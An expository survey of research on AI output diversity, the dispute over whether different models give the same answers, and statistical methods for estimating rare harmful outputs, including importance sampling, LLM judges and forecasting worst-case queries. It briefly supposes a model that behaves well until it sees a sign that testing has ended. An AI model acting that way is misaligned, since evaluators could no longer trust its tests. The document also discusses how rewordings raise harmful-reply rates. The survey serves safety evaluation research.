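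The models' free-form answers support this reading. Dierking and colleagues had a language model rate them from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 means that the answer fully takes the requested side. When they asked the models for the side that training opposed, the average score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after. This is a real loss, but the answers still favored the requested side on average, whereas the same models almost never chose that side's action in the multiple-choice test.

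A smaller experiment with US survey questions also provides evidence against a close link between recognition and steerability. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% after training towards one political group's answers, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

The repair shows that the training hadn't destroyed the ability to take the other side. In free-form answers, steerability ended slightly above its original level, although 13% of the answers were malformed. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so Dierking and colleagues caution that practice on one may have carried over to the other. The repair also didn't always preserve the default. In one of the twelve copies, the share of answers favouring the trained side fell to 35%.

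The repair requires further training, so it does not help someone using the collapsed models. But it means a developer can give a model a firm default and still have it follow other views on request.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way for developers to control the default itself. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear, and training adds a penalty for missing it. At the optimum, the probability of a perspective *s* is proportional to

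*p*(*s*)^(1−*α*) · *q*(*s*)^*α*,

where *p* is its probability under ordinary RLHF, *q* is the target, and *α* runs from 0 to 1 as the new penalty gets stronger. If RLHF would give one side 99% of the time and the target is an even split, the side's share falls to 91% at *α* = 0.5 and to 61% at *α* = 0.9. Within each perspective, the mix of responses stays as RLHF would have it. So far they have tried the method in only two small experiments, where it moved the mix of views closer to the target.

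The one-sided training was artificial, and Dierking and colleagues say they don't mean it to describe deployed models, whose training combines many objectives and values. Their experiment shows that post-training can make a view hard to elicit, but not how often ordinary post-training does so.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) finds that current released instruction-tuned models struggle to adapt to information in the prompt, such as a few examples of a person's answers. The instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were also worse calibrated than their base versions in all ten comparisons, meaning that their probabilities were a poorer guide to the real answers. Post-training doesn't have to make models less steerable, though. A different kind, designed to preserve a range of answers, matched the base models in 28 of 33 comparisons on free-text tasks, beat them in 4 and did worse in 1.

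### A question about antibiotics and a story about a lighthouse

The same change in an output distribution can be an improvement for one request and a loss for another. Suppose one user asks whether antibiotics will cure a cold, and another asks for a story about a lighthouse. For both requests, the base model's replies fall into five kinds, with shares of 60, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and fine-tuning changes the shares to 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1 percent. The effective number of kinds, measured by inverse collision probability, falls from 2.5 to about 1.1 in both cases.

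For the medical question, the common reply is that antibiotics don't work on colds, because viruses cause them. The other four kinds of reply each make a different mistake. Fine-tuning raised the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 96% and made only wrong answers rarer. For the story, the common reply is about a lonely keeper who saves a ship, and the other four kinds have equally good plots. Fine-tuning made those plots ten times rarer without improving any single story.

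Effective semantic diversity distinguishes the two cases. With ten replies to each request, the medical score is 0.10 before and after narrowing, because there is only one valid answer. The story score falls from about 0.36 to 0.14. To calculate these scores, an evaluator first has to decide which differences matter. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts requests into eight categories for this purpose. In problems with a definite answer, the solution method can vary but the answer need not, while in creative writing the plot, genre and setting can all vary.

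Some medical questions have more than one right answer. Patients deciding whether to have knee surgery now or wait may weigh pain, risk and time off work differently. A good reply could describe both options and what each involves, and a model could give that same reply every time without any loss. If a patient says they can't take time off work, the model should take that into account. Matching how often people choose surgery would be a bad standard here, because if 30% of people chose it, the model would recommend it to a random 30% of patients.

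One story can't include every plot, so variety has to come from repeated requests or more specific ones. A reader who dislikes the lonely keeper can ask for a different plot, and if the model writes it well, they lose very little. But a class of thirty pupils who each type the same request will get nearly identical stories, and a writer looking for ideas can't ask for a plot that hasn't occurred to them.

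## The dispute over whether different models give the same answers

If thirty pupils get nearly identical lighthouse stories from one model, having each pupil try a different company's model would help only if those models write different stories. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that separate models often produce strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Critics who reanalysed the study in September 2026 accepted many of its measurements but disputed what they mean.

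### The original study

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a set of about 26,000 English queries from real chatbot conversations. They used GPT-4o to select queries with many valid answers, such as a request for a joke about electric vehicles. Three people judged each of 100 queries from the set, and a majority rated 89 of them open-ended.

They then drew 50 responses to each of 100 queries from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling. They measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine between their sentence embeddings. The main results cover 25 of the larger models:

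- **Within a model:** in 79% of cases, the 50 responses from one model to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. Over the full list, which includes many small models, the figure was about 70%.
- **Between models:** the average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, it was 0.81 between a version of GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Two responses from that GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.88, and two from DeepSeek-V3 had 0.86.

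Rewording the query made little difference. In a test with 42 models and 30 queries, the average similarity between responses was 0.82 when the wording was the same and 0.78 when one response was to the original query and the other to a paraphrase.

The study's best-known figure plots responses from 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

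The dispute affects more than one study because other researchers have adopted these methods. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses the same 100 questions and cosine similarity as a benchmark.

### How a flat picture can mislead

Each embedding is a list of more than a thousand numbers, but the figure has only two axes, which come from principal component analysis. These axes have no fixed meaning, unlike linearity or leniency on a chart of game levels.

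One way to check such a plot is to measure how much of the total variance its two axes capture. If the responses formed two tight clusters, a single axis would capture nearly all of it. The critics collected new responses from 15 mostly newer models on 12 topics, including time, and found that two axes captured only 25% to 41% of the variance. In the time responses from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, two axes captured about 18%.

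Suppose there are *k* equally common kinds of response, all equally far apart. The variance then spreads evenly over *k* − 1 directions, so two axes capture 2/(*k* − 1) of it, which is 40% for six kinds and 25% for nine. A two-dimensional plot can't keep nine points equally far apart, so some kinds will appear closer together than others even though all are equally different.

A low share of variance doesn't prove that there are many ideas, though, because rewordings of one idea also vary in many directions. Of the critics' 12 topics, for example, time had the least varied responses within each model by average distance, but it was among the most varied by two measures of how many directions the responses spread in.

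The more convincing evidence comes from reading the responses. The critics had a language model record everything that each response compared time to:

| Comparison | 15 mostly newer models (750 responses) | 43 models from the original study (2,150 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

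The columns can add up to more than 100% because some responses offer several metaphors. The river is the only main cluster, followed by a long tail of less common images. No person checked the labels systematically, but a separate copy of the model labelled 100 responses from each collection without seeing the earlier labels. Its main label matched one of the original labels for all 100 responses in the first collection and 96 in the second.

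The critics were therefore right that the two-cluster description is wrong, but for this query the correction makes the models look more alike. If responses were split evenly between two metaphors, two picked at random would match half the time. Among the original study's responses that contain only one metaphor, 92% use a river, so two picked at random would both use a river about 85% of the time. Much of the long tail of other metaphors comes from responses that list several options. In the newer collection, 26 of the 37 metaphors appear only in such lists.

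Time also draws unusually repetitive responses. When the critics sorted 100 responses on each of their 12 topics by main idea, the most common idea accounted for 72% of responses about change, 68% about time and 63% about the internet. For the other nine topics, it accounted for 23% to 42%.

### How similar should two responses be?

Interpreting a similarity of 0.8 requires a null baseline, the result to expect if the effect under study were absent. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with the similarity between responses to different queries. The critics repeated that comparison and found a median similarity of about 0.11, with only about 1 pair in 2,000 above 0.8.

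They argue that this baseline is too easy to beat because it compares answers to different queries, such as an introduction to an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same query share a topic and some vocabulary, so they will be more alike than answers to different queries, even if they express different ideas.

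The critics therefore looked for pairs of responses that answer the same query with different ideas, such as describing time as a river or as a thief. They found these pairs by clustering the embeddings for 50 queries and by having a language model label the ideas for 15. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second. The table compares these pairs with the original study's pairs, which came from a decoding method intended to increase variety.

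| Pairs of responses to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study's pairs | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, identified by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, identified by a language model | 54% | 20% |

A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea. The critics also compared pairs of responses that shared an idea with pairs that didn't. The pair with the shared idea had the higher similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

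Even so, the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which implies a lot of repetition. If every pair with the same idea scores above 0.8, and 32% of pairs with different ideas do too, then at least 43% of the original pairs must share an idea, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.32 ≈ 0.61. Using 20% instead of 32% raises the minimum to 52%.

The true minimum could be lower than this estimate. Each of the original pairs came from a single model, whose habitual phrasing might make even its different ideas look alike, while the critics' pairs came from a pool of 43 models. The critics point out that shared style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, but they couldn't rule out an effect within a topic.

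The surviving result also concerns repetition within a model. The evidence that different models resemble one another is weaker. The original similarities ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the critics found a similarity of about 0.71 between different ideas, though 0.82 is well above that. In the critics' data on metaphors, two responses from the same model averaged a similarity of 0.81, and their figures imply about 0.65 for two responses from different models.

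Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity between models by pooling 1,250 responses to each query from 25 models, picking out the 50 most alike, and counting how many models had written them. They found about 8. If each model wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. If the models were interchangeable, each would have about a 12.5% chance of being absent from a random 50, so about 22 models would appear. Eight lies between these extremes, and nobody has worked out how many models to expect when 25 varied models answer the same question.

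### Can a different prompt help?

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling at a temperature of 2. This decoding method excludes words whose probability is too low relative to that of the most likely word. The responses were still very similar, and the researchers concluded that more general solutions were needed in training.

The critics reply that the failure of one decoding method is weak evidence about others, particularly as an earlier reanalysis of human ratings found no evidence that min-p increases variety. They add that the study never showed that a change in training would work. The study does offer an indirect reason to suspect training. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per response and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality. A reward model that scores one of two equally good answers higher could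 teach a language model to favour that answer, but Jiang and colleagues did not train a language model to test this.

To test a simpler remedy, the critics reworded their request for a metaphor in five ways. The most effective version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across 12 topics and 15 models, it raised the average distance between pooled responses from 0.34 to 0.44. Among responses that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to 34%.

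It's less clear that the models had more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase was not statistically significant. The share of responses that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, and those responses could contain many new ideas or just odd wording. The critics didn't check whether quality suffered.

Rewording the prompt did even less to make the models differ from one another. Four of the five new prompts slightly reduced the distance between the models' average responses. Two other measures, which count the directions in which those averages differ, rose modestly. So a better prompt can make each model less repetitive without giving much more reason to switch between models.

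Jiang and colleagues published a revision of their paper on 6 October 2026. It keeps the headline figures but softens the wording about the two clusters, the baseline and the need for solutions in training. These are three of the points the critics raised, though the revision doesn't cite their work. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues still describe the split between river and weaver as a clear pattern, but they acknowledge that this may be an oversimplification and that embedding similarity may miss some creative variation.

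### What human answers would settle

People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. If most people asked for a metaphor today would also choose a river, models that do so are reproducing human habits. The collision ratio *R*, a model's collision probability divided by people's, therefore depends heavily on how often people choose a river. The model responses that use a single metaphor match about 85% of the time. If 90% of people chose a river, *R* would be about 1.04, which is barely any collapse. If 30% chose a river and the rest spread evenly over 70 other images, *R* would be about 8.7.

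The original study collected no human responses to its queries. The critics ran a small pilot with three prompts but did not use the results because they suspected that most of the crowd workers had submitted text written by a language model.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) found a usable set of human answers in OpenAssistant2, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. They chose 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, each with about three answers by different people, and drew 50 responses to each prompt from 23 open models. The table's last column gives the average distance (1 minus the similarity) as a share of the distance between two people's answers.

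| Source of the two answers | Average similarity | Distance relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 | 42% |
| Different models | 0.750 | 73% |
| Different people | 0.657 | 100% |

Switching models therefore recovered some variety, but not as much as asking another person. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The eight exceptions all involved one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

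Comparing different models with different people is fairest, since a person can't answer the same prompt 50 times with a fresh mind. Davey and colleagues argue that comparing one model with many people is also useful, because people who would once have heard from different people may now consult the same model.

The objection about baselines doesn't apply to these results, since the people and the models responded to the same prompts. They don't show how much of the difference is in the ideas, because the models' responses were also longer, averaging 2,337 characters to people's 585. Cutting every response to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between a single model and people, but Davey and colleagues didn't try this when comparing different models. They also used only one embedding model for that comparison.

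Shared style could explain part of the gap. With the same embedding model, the critics found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between model responses that expressed different ideas, higher than the 0.657 between people in Davey and colleagues' data. The two studies used different prompts and languages, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest models may sound more alike than people even when they express different ideas.

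### Counting ideas as well as similarity

Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, used tasks in which it is easier to separate ideas from wording. They compared three models with people on very short stories, slogans for a smartphone and unusual uses for everyday objects. The human answers included 87 stories, 659 slogans from 95 people and 3,047 uses from 109 people. Their measure is

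*ρ* = (1 − *κ*_model) / (1 − *κ*_people),

where *κ* is the expected similarity of two answers from the same source. A value of 1 means that the model is as varied as people, and lower values mean that it is less varied.

| Task and measure of similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, embeddings of the full text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stories, embeddings of plot summaries | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
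| Uses for objects, whether the idea is the same | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The shortfall was smaller for plots than for full texts, so some of the repetition in the stories came from how the models told them. For the uses Claude suggested for objects, *ρ* was only 0.31 with embeddings, but 0.72 when Azad and Baten compared answers by whether they expressed the same idea.

The last row may make the models look more varied than they are, because *ρ* compares the chances that two answers differ. If two people suggest the same use 5% of the time, a *ρ* of 0.87 would mean that two of GPT-5.4's answers match about 17% of the time, for an *R* of about 3.5. So a model can have a *ρ* close to 1 and still repeat ideas several times as often as people do.

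Azad and Baten tested each model separately, so their results concern how much each model repeats itself. The same method could settle more of the dispute if researchers counted how often two different models suggest the same idea and compared that with how often two people do.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion even with human answers. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people's answers to two sentence-completion tasks had a more even spread of words than any model's, measured by normalised entropy. But their Simpson concentration, the collision probability applied to words, was only average. People may use a wide vocabulary and still share a few popular associations.

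Azad and Baten also found that prompts can bring models closer to people. They gave the models 32 different personality profiles instead of repeating one neutral prompt. This increased *ρ* in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For slogans, it rose from 0.18 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.67 to 0.96 for Claude.

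## Estimating the chance of rare harmful outputs

If an evaluator draws 10,000 replies from a model and none is harmful, the model may still produce harmful replies too rarely for the sample to contain one. If each reply is harmful with probability *p*, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this value of *p* the 95% upper limit on the rate, because any higher rate would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. At 3 in 10,000, a service that handles a million queries a day would produce about 300 harmful replies daily.

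After *n* samples without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. An evaluator would need about three million clean samples to bring the limit down to one failure a day at that service. By the same arithmetic, an evaluator needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 event at least once.

Measuring the rate of harmful replies takes many more samples than finding one. If 30,000 samples contain exactly three harmful replies, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 2.9 in 10,000. At that rate, reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate takes about a million samples.

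### Unlikely answers and unusual queries

A model could produce 100 harmful replies to a million queries in very different ways. It might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering any query harmfully, or it might always answer one unusual query in 10,000 harmfully and the rest safely.

Asking one ordinary query 30,000 times will probably produce the unlikely harmful reply, but the evaluator will learn nothing about unusual queries. Collecting one greedy reply to each of 30,000 different queries will probably reveal a query that reliably fails, but may never produce an unlikely reply. With one random reply to each of 30,000 queries, an evaluator can find either problem, but can't tell from a single harmful reply whether the query reliably fails or the reply was unlikely. That matters because anyone who finds a query that reliably fails can get a harmful reply whenever they want one.

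Post-training usually makes harmful replies improbable but not impossible. Angell and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 replies from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 313 harmful requests, and 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful replies to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. Such tests take a lot of computation, since generating 10,000 replies to each of 313 requests means more than three million replies per model.

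### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling reduces the cost. Angell and colleagues draw replies from a version of the model that they have made likelier to misbehave, then correct for the change. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that the original model gives the reply *x*, and *q*(*x*) for the probability that the altered model gives it. Let *h*(*x*) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With *k* replies from the altered model, the estimate of the original model's harm rate is

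(1/*k*) · Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] · *h*(*xᵢ*).

The weight of a reply is the ratio *p*/*q*. If the altered model gives some reply 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts as a thousandth. Averaged over many repetitions of the procedure, the estimate is exactly right, because multiplying *q*(*x*) by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) gives *p*(*x*). This requires the altered model to be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can.

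Suppose the original model has only one harmful reply, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives that reply half the time. The reply's weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the true probability. The standard error is about 4.5% of that probability. A sample of 500 replies drawn directly from the original model would include no harmful ones 95% of the time, and matching that standard error would take about five million direct samples.

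The savings are much smaller in practice, because a real model has many possible harmful replies and their weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Making the altered model produce harmful replies more often doesn't always help, because its replies also become less like the original model's, which makes the weights vary more.

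Importance sampling can also go wrong without warning. Suppose the original model has two harmful replies, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The altered model gives the first half the time and the second once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will almost always miss the second reply, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. In about one run in 200, the second reply will appear with a weight of 5, and the estimate will be roughly 100 times too high. The estimate is still correct when averaged over many runs, but a single run will probably give a figure that is too low.

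Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query, leaving out queries for which direct sampling found nothing harmful. This check is reasonable for rates down to about 1 in 10,000, but it can't confirm much smaller ones. Their estimation method requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

### When the judge makes mistakes

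Nobody can read millions of replies, so evaluators have a language model judge them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the rate such a judge will report:

reported rate = *θ* · *s* + (1 − *θ*) · *f*,

where *θ* is the true rate, *s* is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and *f* is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. In a million replies, it will flag about 90 harmful ones and 1,000 safe ones. The reported rate will be 11 times too high.

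The false alarms matter less when harm is more common. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), when the true rate of harm is 0.1%, the same 0.1% error makes about half of the flagged items false alarms.

An evaluator who knows *s* and *f* can solve the formula for the true rate:

*θ* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

But this requires knowing *f* very precisely. In the example, reducing its standard error to a tenth of the true harm rate would take about 10 million safe replies with reliable labels. It's much easier to have people check the 1,090 flagged replies. That removes the false alarms, although it doesn't reveal the ten harmful replies the judge missed.

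A judge can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in agents handling transactions. In one test the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had nothing to scale up, and only human labels could put a limit on the true rate.

The number of queries with at least one harmful reply is especially sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 10,000, a query that never produces a harmful reply still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 samples. Some of Angell and colleagues' 74.0% could come from such errors. Each query's rate of harmful replies is less sensitive, because one false flag in 10,000 samples adds only 0.01 percentage points.

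### Methods from physics

Physicists and chemists have long studied rare events, such as a molecule changing shape, by simulating them more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, applied these methods to TinyStories-8M, a small model that learned from children's stories. They asked how often it continues a story in text that is very hard to read. Their measure was the automated readability index:

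4.71 · (characters per word) + 0.5 · (words per sentence) − 21.43.

A score of 1 corresponds to a reader aged five or six, and 14 to a university student. The procedure starts from an ordinary continuation of a story about a rhinoceros and then repeats these steps:

1. Cut the text at a random point and have the model write a new ending.
2. Accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours harder text.
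3. After many rounds, make the preference for hard text stronger and continue.

The procedure draws each text *x* with probability proportional to *p*(*x*) · exp(*b* · *s*(*x*)), where *s*(*x*) is the readability score and *b* is the strength of the preference. This has the same form as the target distribution of RL with a KL penalty, with the readability score as the reward. But Dorman and colleagues don't train the model, and because they know the preference, they can remove its effect afterwards and recover the original probabilities.

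Dorman and colleagues gave direct sampling and the new procedure about 400 million tokens each. Direct sampling produced 4.2 million continuations but few or none of the hardest texts. The new procedure produced plenty of them and estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. Doubling the number of steps could still change the estimates in the far tail substantially, so the researchers regard those figures as probably right only to the order of magnitude.

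Among the sampled failures, many of the hardest texts degenerated into one syllable repeated dozens of times. No person would write that, but the model gave such text a fairly high probability because each repetition makes another more likely.

This procedure is harder to apply to harmful replies because harm, unlike readability, often doesn't change gradually. If almost every reply is a plain refusal with a harm score of zero, the procedure can't rank the refusals by how close they are to a harmful reply. Dorman and colleagues suggest finding a smoother measure that correlates with the behaviour of interest.

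### Small changes to the query

Each of these estimates is for one exact query, and a small change in wording can greatly change the rate. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. For a request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.02% to 45%.

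These are the worst of 25 rewordings, so they don't show what a typical change in wording does. The figure of 5 in a trillion is also far too small to check. But when Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies appeared after fewer samples, as predicted. So testing one wording many times is a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

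### Rare queries

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied rare outputs in a deliberately simple setting. It used three very small language models with greedy decoding, so each input always gave the same output. The inputs were random strings of a given type, such as jumbled Spanish words, and the task was to estimate how often the model would produce one particular token next.

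The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that make the target token likelier, then weights them by how often they would occur at random.
- **Activation extrapolation** records the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often they would produce the target token. One version splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts vary independently.

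Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that output is easy if you treat the outputs as random. A model that behaved well until it saw a rare sign that testing was over could pose the same difficulty.

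The setting is far from real use, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge. People don't type random tokens, and a developer worried about a single token could block it.

### Scoring the estimates

To compare methods, an evaluator has to decide how bad each error is. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on *r*, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = *r* − ln *r* − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. Penalising underestimates more makes sense if the danger is releasing an unsafe model, but an estimate of exactly zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

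Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a loss that stays finite at zero. For a true probability *p* and an estimate *p̂*, it is

∫ (*t* − *p*) / (*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, from *t* = *p* to *t* = *p̂*.

The small constant *ε* keeps the result finite, and *α* sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With *α* = 2 and *ε* = 0, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. With *α* = 1.5, estimates ten times too low and ten times too high score about the same.

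The choice of *α* changed which method did better. Parulekar and Liu compared their new method with Wu and Hilton's extrapolation from recombined records. With *α* = 1.5, the new method did better on two of the three models and tied on the other. With *α* = 2, the older method did better, because it tends to overestimate and the loss penalizes overestimates lightly. Both results are valid, so an evaluator should decide how much each kind of error matters before comparing methods.

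Importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens because its search found no input that triggered them. This failure is dangerous in a safety test because a safe model would also get an estimate of zero.

### Working towards a failure in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method splits one very rare event into several less rare ones. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often random prompts lead to extremely long replies. They try some prompts, keep the 10% with the longest replies, and make small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose replies are at least as long. They then keep the top 10% of the new set and repeat the process. If 20% of the prompts produce replies longer than the target length after three such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002.

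*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models, and in some cases 200 replies were enough for an estimate. On the two commercial models, the researchers measured only excessive length, which wastes computing power but isn't harmful in the sense of this section. Length suits the method because it can be measured for every reply, so the evaluator can always tell which prompts produce replies closer to the target.

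The prompts were sequences of tokens chosen using another language model's internal representation of its vocabulary. Using a different model to choose the tokens substantially changed the estimated probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to the inputs of tests that models get almost entirely right. It finds that failure rates still differ by up to a factor of 2.4 among models with more than 99.9% accuracy. The standard errors were around 1% of the estimated rates. One of these models failed on about 0.025% of inputs, and plain sampling would need roughly 39 million tries to estimate that rate with the same precision.

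### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be once a model is in wide use. Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to predict this from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single reply to the query shows a given behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 even if its first hundred replies are all safe, so these probabilities provide information that a count of failures would miss.

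The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is likelier to include an unusually effective one. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only 1 query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*d*),

where *C* and *d* are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and this formula corresponds to one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

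In practice, the formula means that each tenfold increase in *n* shrinks the exponent by the same proportion. Suppose the top 1 in 10 test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 100 at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter, the forecasts are:

| Queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
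| 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 1,000 |

Small differences in the test can change the forecast greatly. If the value for the top 1 in 100 were 3 in a million instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 15 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten queries makes their forecasts sensitive to chance.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with two Claude models and the corresponding base models. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the values for all the test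 queries instead of only the highest values, was too low 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. With 900 queries and a forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

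In these tests, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring how often a query produces any harmful reply would have required a great deal of sampling. This understates the real risk, since the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

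Angell and colleagues replaced the shortcut with importance sampling. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst elicitation probabilities among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the results for entirely new requests would be a harder test.

Small risks add up over many queries, so the overall risk can be high even if no single query has a high elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

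All these forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The formula also can't account for a kind of query that is missing from the test. If 1 query in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably makes the model misbehave, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, in which case the ten highest values won't reflect it.

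### Replaying real conversations

Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing a new model on real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
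2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade the replies for each known kind, and use the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, along with its failure rate on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real queries that had made earlier models misbehave.

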